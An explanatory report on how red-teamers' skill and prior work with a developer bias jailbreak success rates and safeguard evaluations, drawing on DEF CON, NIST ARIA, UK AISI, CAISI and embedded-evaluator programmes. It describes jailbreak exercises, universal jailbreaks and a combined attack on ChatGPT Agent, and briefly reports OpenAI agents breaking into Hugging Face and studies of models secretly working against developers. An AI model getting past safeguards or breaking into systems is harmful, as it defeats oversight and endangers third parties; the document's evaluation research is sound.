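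Personal experience of a harm is another kind of knowledge that a developer's staff may lack. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from groups that are often stereotyped spent up to 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful output from a model. The researchers counted 52 of their 82 attempts as successful and 14 as ambiguous. The participants could therefore find such flaws quickly, without a long campaign, but it would take a comparison group to show that other testers would have missed them. The participants also found it mentally demanding and emotionally taxing to provoke insults aimed at themselves.

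Testers' professional backgrounds can affect how they approach the work, even before they write a prompt. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of red-teaming prompts. The practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. The researchers also concluded that the practitioners' ideas about risk led them to overlook who uses a model, in what context and through what type of interaction. Even a tester who is excellent at attacking models can miss a harm they didn't think to look for.

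### Experience with the particular model

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that researchers specify in advance how familiar participants are with the model under test and what chances they have to use it repeatedly, since people learn and adapt. They also recommend varying both where possible. In the RAND exercise, for example, every cell received a two-page introduction to working with a chatbot, and one cell found that persistence helped with its model. A tester who gave up at the first refusal would have recorded the same safeguards as stronger.

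General experience with AI can also make up for a lack of other skills. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) breaks down results by expertise for people who used AI to solve security puzzles, though they did not attack the AI itself. Of those who reported expertise in neither AI nor security competitions, 85% completed at most one challenge. Of those who reported high expertise in AI but little in competitions, 91% completed more than one. Participants rated their own expertise, so these groups are approximate.

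In the same competition, eight of the ten highest scorers had attended no more than two earlier competitions, so years of experience may be an unreliable measure of skill. A report that described its red-teamers only by their time in the field could have made this group look weak.

Unfamiliarity with the model is a particular problem for tests before release, when only people the developer admits can practise on it. Red-teamers who get two weeks with a new model may know it less well than an attacker who has used the public version for six months.

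### Why a pooled success rate can mislead

When a developer combines testers of different skill into one success rate, the result may not describe any of them. In an invented example, ten specialists and ninety novices each make one attempt to break a system. The specialists succeed 40% of the time and the novices 1% of the time. The pooled rate is

(10 × 0.40 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 4.9%

The 4.9% success rate is one-eighth of the specialists' rate and nearly five times the novices' rate, so it is a poor estimate for either group.

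The pooled rate also changes with the mix of testers. Suppose the developer tests its next model with five specialists and ninety-five novices. Half of the specialists succeed, and the novices still succeed 1% of the time, so the pooled rate is 3.45%. The developer could report that successful attacks had fallen by about 30%, even though specialists broke the new model more often than before.

Counting attempts instead of people can change the figure again. If the original ten specialists made half of all the attempts, the pooled rate would be 20.5%. Reporting each group's rate separately, with its number of attempts, avoids this problem. A small group's rate will be rough (four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%), but it is at least an estimate for a specific kind of tester.

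Real exercises also pool people of very different ability. At the 2023 DEF CON security conference, 2,244 people took part in a public red-teaming event over two and a half days. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations with the models. Participants submitted 6,384 of these as successful attacks, and the organisers accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%.

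The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%, about twice the crowd's rate. The first-place winner had 21 accepted, compared with an average of about 1.2 per participant. The crowd included 220 students as well as people attending the conference, but the slides do not break down the results by experience. They also combine 21 very different challenges, from getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake to getting it to reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers accepted 42% of submissions overall, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often a professional, or a beginner, could break one of these models.

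### The case for public participation

In the autumn of 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an online red-teaming exercise for the public in a pilot for its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol and that 457 did. Their tasks included getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant to make factual errors, and an entertainment guide to reveal spoilers.

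In NIST's account of the full pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST put these through model testing, red-teaming and field testing. It then combined expert annotators' judgements with the testers' own perceptions, so the assessment did not rely only on testers judging their own work (NIST, 2025).

Kennedy and colleagues argue that exercises like this can find harms that developers' own teams miss. They cite the criticism that in-house teams are often not diverse enough and favor the developer's categories of harm over those users would describe. Organisers who recruit from a whole country or region can find testers who know the norms of the places where people will use the system. Smaller companies that cannot afford their own red teams would also benefit. Several of Kennedy's group work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit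 that helped run the exercises, so they have a stake in the method. But the Singapore challenge supports them on at least one point, since its participants identified biases that a standard list left out.

Recruiting testers from varied backgrounds does not make them good at breaking safeguards. Ganguli and colleagues' 324 crowdworkers missed types of attack that Anthropic's staff found in informal testing. A hundred people from twenty countries who all stop at the first refusal may reveal a wide range of everyday problems, but they provide almost no evidence about what a patient professional could do. A developer that wants to make claims about both everyday problems and skilled attacks needs to recruit for attack skill as well as varied backgrounds.

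The organisers of the ARIA exercise chose red-teamers for a later event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security, from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. Kennedy and colleagues say that the team still came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. Choosing people by their results is more reliable than asking them how skilled they are. But someone who is good at getting film spoilers out of a model may be no use in testing a safeguard against biological weapons, because they would not know what to ask for.

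### Matching testers to threat actors

If the testers are more or less skilled than the threat actor, their results carry over in some directions but not in others:

| Testers | If nobody succeeds | If somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Similar novices would probably struggle, but skilled attackers might not | Skilled attackers could very likely succeed too |
| Specialists | Novices working alone would probably fail | Novices could succeed if the specialists' method also works for them |

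The bottom right cell of the table is often the hardest to determine. Some jailbreaks are fixed text that anyone can copy, while others depend on the attacker's judgement at every step. In the agent competition with almost 2,000 participants, attacks also worked on models that had not been part of the contest, so at least some did not need an expert to adjust them to each target. A developer can check directly whether novices can repeat a specialist's attack by giving them the written method under controlled conditions.

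If specialists ignore simple approaches and fail to break a system, their failure is weaker evidence that novices would fail too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides some evidence of how skilled and unskilled searches differ. Attack techniques chosen by experts succeeded more often than random combinations against every model, but both exposed the same weak points. An unskilled search may therefore show where a system is weak but understate how weak it is.

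For some threats, testers with modest skills may be realistic. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that ordinary users' jailbreak attempts are not much more complex than normal conversation. A developer worried about casual misuse could reasonably recruit testers who write like these users. But a message's complexity doesn't measure how well it works, and the study notes that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist or appear later.

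Matching testers to the threat actor is also difficult when that actor is a group. A biologist who cannot jailbreak a chatbot and a jailbreaker who knows no biology might each fail alone but succeed together. A developer that claims its safeguards would stop an organised group should therefore test them with teams that combine the relevant skills, as RAND tried to do with its main cells.

The same problem arises when developers test what a model can do without safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring "uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone, as a ratio:

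*U* = performance with the AI / performance without it

In an invented example, a novice scores 1 out of 10 on a task alone and 4 with a model's help, while a specialist goes from 8 to 9. Uplift, the score with the model divided by the score without it, is 4 for the novice and about 1.1 for the specialist, although the specialist remains far more capable. A developer that tested only specialists could conclude that the model adds almost nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues treat a novice who could do nothing alone but succeeds with the model as a special case that deserves the closest scrutiny, because the ratio is then infinite.

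Mouton and colleagues found that chatbots made no measurable difference in their exercise, and suggested that one possible reason was a poor match between the testers and real attackers. The main teams had relevant research experience but may have lacked the expertise to behave as real attackers would. If so, the exercise could have found no effect even if chatbots would have helped a real group of attackers.

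## How can earlier work with the developer make safeguards look stronger than they are?

A developer that has found testers suited to the threat it is worried about will probably want them back for the next model, because skilled people are scarce and those who already know the system need less preparation. But if the developer has used their earlier attacks to improve its safeguards, these testers may find far less the second time than equally skilled new testers would.

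A familiar team has tested the developer's systems before, and the developer has seen its methods. A fresh team uses methods the developer had not seen when it built the safeguards under test.

### How repairs become fitted to known testers

A red team finds several ways past a chatbot's safeguards and reports them. The developer's staff use these reports to train the model to refuse such requests, or to train a filter to recognise them. They may first generate many variations of the reported attacks, so that the fix covers more than the exact wording.

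Some months later, the developer invites the team to test its next version. The testers begin with the methods they know best, and most of these now fail. They report fewer successes than last time, and the developer publishes the lower figure.

The figure is accurate, and the safeguards have probably improved, since anyone else using those methods would now fail more often too. But the developer blocked methods it already knew about, so the figure doesn't show whether the safeguards would stop a method it had never seen.

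Kaur's formula for clean results shows how much this can weaken the evidence. In the earlier example, a skilled team's failure cut the odds that the system was weak to a ninth of what they were. Suppose the developer then blocks most of that team's methods but leaves the system weak against other methods. If the team's chance of breaking this weak system falls from 90% to 30%, and its chance against a strong one stays at 10%, its failure multiplies the odds by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, which is weak evidence even though the team is as skilled as before.

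This bias comes from what the developer has learned about the testers' methods, so it can occur even if the testers are honest, try as hard as they did the first time and have no financial interest in the result. Payment and contracts can create separate biases. A firm that has worked for the developer for years on something unrelated might still be a fresh team if the developer has never seen how it attacks safeguards.

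A team that has never worked with the developer can also make safeguards look stronger than they are if an earlier team used similar methods. Suppose two security firms train their staff on the same public collection of jailbreaks. The developer hires the first firm, fixes what it finds, and then hires the second for an independent view. Many of the second firm's attacks will fail because the first firm has already reported similar ones.

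Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations used their first rounds of red-teaming to decide which risks to investigate further. This is an efficient way to find more flaws of a known kind, but it sends later testers to the areas the developer has probably repaired most. A risk that the first team overlooked may get neither repairs nor further testing.

### An example with ten methods

In an invented example, ten methods initially get past a chatbot's safeguards, and a familiar team knows six of them. After the team's first test, the developer blocks five of those six and does nothing about the other four, which it hasn't heard of.

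When the team returns, only one of its six methods (17%) still works, but five of all ten methods (50%) do. Anyone who took the team's success rate as the general rate would underestimate the general rate by a factor of three.

Repairs can also generalise, stopping methods the developer never saw. Suppose the developer blocks the five methods by fixing a deeper weakness, and all four unknown methods stop working too. Only one of the ten methods still works, and it is one the team knows. The team's rate is still 17%, but the rate across all ten is now 10%, so the bias has reversed and the safeguards look weaker than they are.

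| What the developer has blocked | Success rate of the team's six methods | Success rate of all ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Five methods the team knows | 17% | 50% |
| All six methods the team knows | 0% | 40% |
| Five the team knows and the four it doesn't | 17% | 10% |

The direction of the bias depends on how thoroughly the developer has blocked each group of methods. If there are *N* methods in all, the team knows *k* of them, and the developer has blocked *b* of those and *c* of the others, then the team's rate is too low when

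*b* / *k* > *c* / (*N* − *k*)

The safeguards look stronger than they are if the developer has blocked a larger share of the methods the team knows than of the methods it doesn't. A team that uses only the six methods it knows can't tell the developer whether this has happened, because it never tries the other four.

If the developer has blocked all six of the team's methods, the team finds nothing, and the developer can report a clean result. But a new team that picks three of the ten methods at random has an 83% chance of picking at least one that works.

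The list of methods also grows. The AI Security Institute warns that safeguards robust enough at release may not stay that way as new jailbreaks develop, and recommends reassessing them regularly. If outsiders invent two more working methods after the developer has blocked the team's six, the success rate across all twelve rises to 50%, but the familiar team would still report 0% if it kept to its old methods.

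The example assumes that attackers are equally likely to use every method, which might not be true of real attackers. Suppose the developer has blocked five of the team's six methods, and attackers choose one of those six 90% of the time. An average attempt then succeeds 25% of the time, which is much closer to the team's 17% than to 50%. So a familiar team's result is less misleading when attackers use much the same methods as the team. This overlap makes little difference if the attacker is persistent, because someone whose first method fails can try others until they find one the developer left open.

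### What happens when researchers reuse a test set

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem with test data. They train a program on one set of examples and check it on a separate set, called a holdout or test set. The holdout score is a fair estimate of how well the program will do on new examples, as long as nobody used that set to build the program. In practice, people often check the score, adjust the program and check again, which can overfit the program to peculiarities of the holdout set.

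Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label that was equally likely to be 1 or −1 regardless of the attributes, so no program could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time.

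The imaginary analyst in this experiment looks for attributes that seem to predict the label, and keeps those whose correlation with it has the same direction in both sets and reaches a minimum strength in each. A worthless attribute passes both checks about 5% of the time, so around 500 of the 10,000 pass by luck. When the analyst combines 500 attributes into one classifier, it appears to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy is 50%.

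The mistake was using the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to score the result. The same problem can arise when a developer uses a red team's first round of attacks to shape the filters and the same team's second round to test them.

Overfitting can occur even when people never see the test data. In contests run by Kaggle, only the organisers have the test set used to score each entry. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that comparing scores on this reused set with scores on a set used only once frequently reveals significant overfitting. The scores alone had given entrants enough information to fit their programs to the test.

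Before the work of Dwork and colleagues, the only generally safe approach known was to collect new holdout data whenever an analysis depended on earlier results. The red-teaming equivalent is to bring in a fresh team each time. New data is often expensive, so Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets analysts reuse a holdout set by revealing very little about it.

The analyst sends Thresholdout a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers are close, it returns the training-set answer, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The threshold is noisy too, which makes it harder to work out the holdout answer by asking many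 similar questions. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more answers.

With Thresholdout, the analyst in the experiment no longer got the false 63%. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and she could still use them to build a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues proved that the algorithm can safely answer a very large number of questions, as long as relatively few of them expose overfitting.

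### Why a supply of new questions may not be enough

The Kaggle contests used fixed test sets, but human testers can ask something different each time. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, relies on such new questions. Visitors type any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. In principle, a developer should find it hard to fit a model to questions nobody has asked yet.

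But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the prompts visitors sent in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% with near-copies included. A company that had collected one month's prompts would therefore have a head start on the next month's.

To estimate how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They compared each version's answers to 500 Arena questions with those of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested each version on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

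| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. Overfitting may not explain all of the gain, though, because an AI model judged the answers and a multiple-choice exam might not measure a real improvement in conversation. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard and had questioned the organisers about how rarely visitors saw them.

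A developer can tailor a model to its judges without training on anything they wrote. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions of Meta's models on the Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The site let some companies test many versions and publish only the best score, which rewards luck as well as quality. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error around 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

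The same thing could happen in red-teaming. If a developer shows one team several versions of its safeguards and releases the one the team found hardest to break, it may be choosing the version that benefits most from that team's weaknesses. The published result would then look better than a new team's result, even if the developer had never trained on any of the first team's attacks.

### Where human testers differ from a test set

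Testers, unlike a fixed test set, can change their approach in response to a repair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists red teams' ability to adapt their evaluations to the system being tested as a key advantage over benchmarks. In the ten-method example, a familiar team with one working method out of six might invent a seventh that also works. Its success rate would rise from 17% to 29%, and the developer would learn about a weakness it hadn't known to fix. A familiar team might find such a method faster than a fresh one because it knows the system.

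The guarantees for Thresholdout also require the holdout set to be a random sample of the kind of data that the program will handle later. Red-teaming doesn't meet this condition because nobody can draw a random sample of future attackers, so even a fresh team may not resemble them. A developer also couldn't manage with the vague answers that Thresholdout gives, because its staff usually need to know exactly how an attack worked to repair a flaw.

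Clymer and colleagues warn that red-teamers may also become bored over time and stop looking for new attacks, which would make the safeguards look stronger. Their hypothetical developer pays contractors a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. If the developer has blocked only some contractors' methods, this should favour the ones whose methods still work. But if it has blocked everyone's methods equally, comparing contractors won't reveal the problem because they will all do badly.

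Earlier work with the developer can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. A returning tester may already know the answer to a forbidden question from an earlier round, which makes it easier to notice the model's mistakes and push it towards the right answer. Clymer and colleagues consider giving all testers the target information in advance, while forbidding them to feed it to the model and have it repeated back. This is less realistic, but it would remove returning testers' advantage over new ones.

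### How SecureBio keeps its tests from developers

Evaluators can make overfitting harder by limiting what a developer learns from a test. SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses biological risks from AI models, keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside. It regularly runs models on these tasks and compares the results with those from its other tasks. A mismatch could be a sign that a developer has fitted its model to the tasks that others have seen.

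SecureBio also runs private evaluations for developers. It withholds the solutions and other scoring information, and it reports only overall summary statistics, so that developers can't identify individual tasks and optimise for them. Developers may not train on any part of its evaluations. SecureBio adds "canary strings" to its tests, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked copies easier to find, and checks whether any tasks have become public.

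Like Thresholdout, these practices give developers little information per test. Developers can still learn something from summary scores, as the Kaggle contests showed, which is a good reason to keep a separate holdout set as well.

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the people who build the safeguards don't see the harmful requests that testers will try to get answered, or the process for generating them. If they did, they might, perhaps without meaning to, build safeguards that work unusually well on those requests.

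Keeping the questions secret doesn't keep the attack methods secret. An attack will fail if it uses a method that the safeguards' builders have already blocked, even if they have never seen the question.

Attack methods are also much harder to keep secret. When testers attack a model on the developer's servers, the developer can usually record everything they type, so they may give away a new method by using it once. An evaluator could ask the developer not to study the records, or refuse to explain how an attack worked. That would preserve the method for the next test but leave the flaw open to anyone else who discovered it. SecureBio can withhold the answers to its biology tasks without leaving flaws open, because a developer doesn't need those answers to repair its safeguards.

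### How strong the evidence is

A short literature search found no study that tested the same safeguards with both a team that had worked with the developer and a new team. There are good reasons to expect earlier work to make safeguards look stronger than they are, but the size of the effect is unknown. It may also vary widely between developers, because some fixes work much better than others against new attacks.

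Comparing published results is unlikely to settle the question. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

Security researchers have often found that defences which stop known attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them. This makes it plausible that safeguards can become fitted to testers the developer has worked with before. The finding doesn't show how much this would bias a familiar team's results, because that team can adapt too.

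The closest evidence comes from interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025) with 17 people who carry out or study red-teaming, ten of them at technology companies. The researchers found that defence teams that know in advance which categories of attack to expect often strengthen the system against those categories first, so red-teamers who then use the same categories achieve less.

One participant, an outside expert, said that his red team had to come up with new strategies and avoid reusing old ones. The researchers regard this as another form of rigidity, because the team may stop exploring anything the defenders have already accounted for. A repair may then fail without anyone noticing, so a clean result from such a team may not even show that the old methods still fail.

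*Organization Matters* suggests involving people from outside the organisation, who can bring new ideas about possible threats. Its interviews show that defenders prepare for attacks they expect, but not how much this lowers testers' success rates. Many participants worked inside the companies whose systems they tested, so their experience may not apply to external red-teamers who return after several months.

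Published trends from a single team are hard to interpret for the same reason. The AI Security Institute's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier models but several hours in later ones, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The institute treats the longer times as a sign that the safeguards have improved significantly, though every system its red-teamers tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

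The institute is probably a familiar team to at least some developers. OpenAI gave it in-depth access to its systems, including non-public prototypes of safeguards. In CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before models are widely used. If developers had already fixed what the institute found in earlier models, its testers would need longer to break later ones, even if a new team could still break them quickly.

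This may explain part of the increase, but the institute doesn't make this claim. Its testers also gained experience over the same period, and their access to OpenAI's prototypes should have helped them find flaws faster. Both would have shortened the times, so the safeguards could have improved even more than the trend suggests. To determine which effect was larger, a second team, whose methods the developers had not seen, would have to attack the same models.

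## When is a familiar team the better choice, and how can its results be checked?

A familiar team is often the better choice for finding and repairing flaws. But if the developer has fitted its safeguards to that team's methods, the team's later results can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. This becomes a problem when the developer presents the team's failure to break them as evidence of how strangers would do.

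### What a returning team can do

A new team spends part of its time finding out how the system behaves and what it refuses. In an invented example, this takes five days, while a returning team needs one day to catch up on recent changes. If the developer allows five days of access, the new team has no time left for serious attacks and the returning team has four days. With 20 days of access, the new team has 15 and the returning team has 19, so familiarity matters much less.

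Short tests are common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that external evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, but a returning team can at least reuse what it built last time.

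A familiar team can also reuse what it learned in earlier work. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR could then focus on what had changed.

Giving the same team access again also takes a developer little extra work. Before it shows outsiders how its safeguards work, a developer may need to arrange secure accounts, legal agreements and supervised rooms, and Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may not have the staff to do this. Once the arrangements exist, the developer can extend them when the team returns.

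Familiar teams are especially useful for checking repairs. The people who found a flaw know which variations of their attack worked and which nearly worked, so they can tell whether a repair removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one version of the attack. A new team would have to reconstruct those details from a written report, or might never test the repaired part.

Long acquaintance with a developer doesn't necessarily make evaluators lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, drawing on non-public information from a previous review. It found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This is only one case, and METR was reviewing an argument rather than attacking safeguards.

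### Joint testing by governments and developers in 2025

The best-documented continuing relationships are those of OpenAI and Anthropic with two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The two bodies published their first joint test of an Anthropic model in November 2024, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, and UK AISI had already worked with Anthropic on an earlier version. Both bodies were therefore familiar teams by September 2025, when the companies described the collaborations.

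CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and learned how the system was built. It later tested the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the computers the agent could reach during a session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

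A team on a short contract might have reported the two flaws as harmless and left. CAISI's success also depended on expertise in both conventional security and AI, in addition to familiarity.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of the safeguards
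- versions of the models with some safeguards removed
- internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- test set-ups in which OpenAI had switched off particular defences

UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

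Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, along with unprotected models, descriptions of the safeguards and lists of known flaws. It also let testers see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports flaws found both before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some individually and, in one case, restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

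That difference affects how well the repairs will work against attackers other than the testers. A restructured system is more likely to stop methods that the testers never tried. By contrast, OpenAI improved its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, and measured the improvement on the same set. This is a sensible way to close known gaps, but a better score on that set is only weak evidence that the monitoring will catch anyone else's jailbreaks.

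Both companies conclude that continuing work finds more than one-off tests do, and Anthropic argues that testers who know a system deeply can uncover more complex flaws. Both give examples, but neither compares them with what a new team found on the same versions, or gives success rates before and after the repairs. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says its evaluations benefited from them. It does not report the results, which are in the companies' posts.

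### Why inside knowledge can make safeguards look weaker

A familiar team may find flaws that an ordinary outsider would miss. OpenAI says real attackers would not have had UK AISI's access to the monitors' reasoning or details of the safeguards' design. OpenAI had also switched off its system for banning accounts. Otherwise, the many warnings UK AISI set off while developing its later attacks would probably have led to a ban before it finished.

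This point is fair, though OpenAI has an interest in making it because it makes the universal jailbreaks that testers kept finding seem less serious. If testers need ten hours with access to the classifiers' scores, an outsider without that access might need a hundred. A safeguard that fails against an informed team can still stop a novice.

Inside knowledge therefore biases a familiar team's result in the opposite direction from the developer's repairs. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody can assume they do.

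### Knowledge from access and knowledge from repetition

Charnock and colleagues propose a vocabulary for describing what evaluators receive. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because more of one doesn't fully make up for less of another. For example, an evaluator with excellent documents but only a week may not have time to read them.

They then combine model access and information into three levels:

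| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send inputs and read outputs | Minimal, such as a list of the safeguards in place |
| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal signals, such as classifier responses | Substantial, such as the design of filters and the thresholds at which they act |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can inspect and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and direct access to safety classifiers |

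The levels are for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, though much of the information they cover is about safeguards. The government testers who saw Anthropic's classifier scores and how its safeguards were designed were closest to AL2.

This scheme doesn't take into account how often a team has worked with the developer. A developer could give a new team AL2 access from the start, so the team would have inside knowledge while its methods were still new to the developer. Another team could attack the public version of a chatbot for three years and never get beyond AL1. That team would know a lot about how the system tends to behave, and if it reported its findings, the developer would know its methods too.

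The longer a red team works with a developer, the more access and experience of the system it tends to have, which helps its testing. Over the same period, the developer tends to learn how the team attacks, which hinders it. Readers can't separate these effects if a report describes its red-teamers only as "long-standing partners". They could begin to separate them if the report also gave the team's access level and the number of earlier rounds.

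### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go much further than repeated testing by embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, and talk to staff.

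That announcement named the consulting company Accenture as a partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report.

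OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

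NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts Altman's pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz points out that the engagements are short, that assessors cannot access OpenAI's internal messaging, and that the company limits whom they can talk to. He still considers the four organisations good choices and the projects worthwhile.

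Most of this work is about whether the models misbehave or the company manages risk well. Only part of it tests whether an outsider could get past a chatbot's safeguards. A system card's mention of "embedded evaluators" is evidence of resistance to jailbreaks only if the evaluators attacked those safeguards.

Having testers continuously present inside the company can still make red-team results more trustworthy. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. Someone inside the company could compare the two versions and check whether a promised fix had reached the product.

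An evaluator with access to the developer's training data and earlier red-team reports could also check whether a supposedly fresh team really was fresh, by searching those records for the team's methods. The evaluator wouldn't have to take part in the attack. Outsiders can't usually make this check because they don't know which attacks the developer has trained its filters on.

More time also helps. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Having more people on site for months should reduce this problem but may not remove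 it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with what Anthropic produces.

People who work in a developer's offices, on its computers, will find it hard to keep their attack methods from the developer, so their attacks are less likely to be new to it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes talks about having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, to stop trade secrets from leaking. The same arrangement would let the company learn the teams' methods. An embedded evaluator who later attacked the safeguards would be about as familiar to the developer as a tester can be.

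An organisation could try to keep some of its staff separate from the team embedded with a developer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work. This keeps inside knowledge from spreading through METR, but it doesn't make the other researchers new to Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* lists several earlier projects with Anthropic, including a red-team test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, so Anthropic has probably already seen some of METR's methods.

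### Testing familiar and fresh teams side by side

No published study seems to have measured how much familiarity changes a result, so a developer that wants to know would have to measure it itself. The most direct way is to have a familiar team and a fresh team attack the same frozen copy of the system at the same time, so that repairs don't help or hinder either team. The developer also keeps the teams apart.

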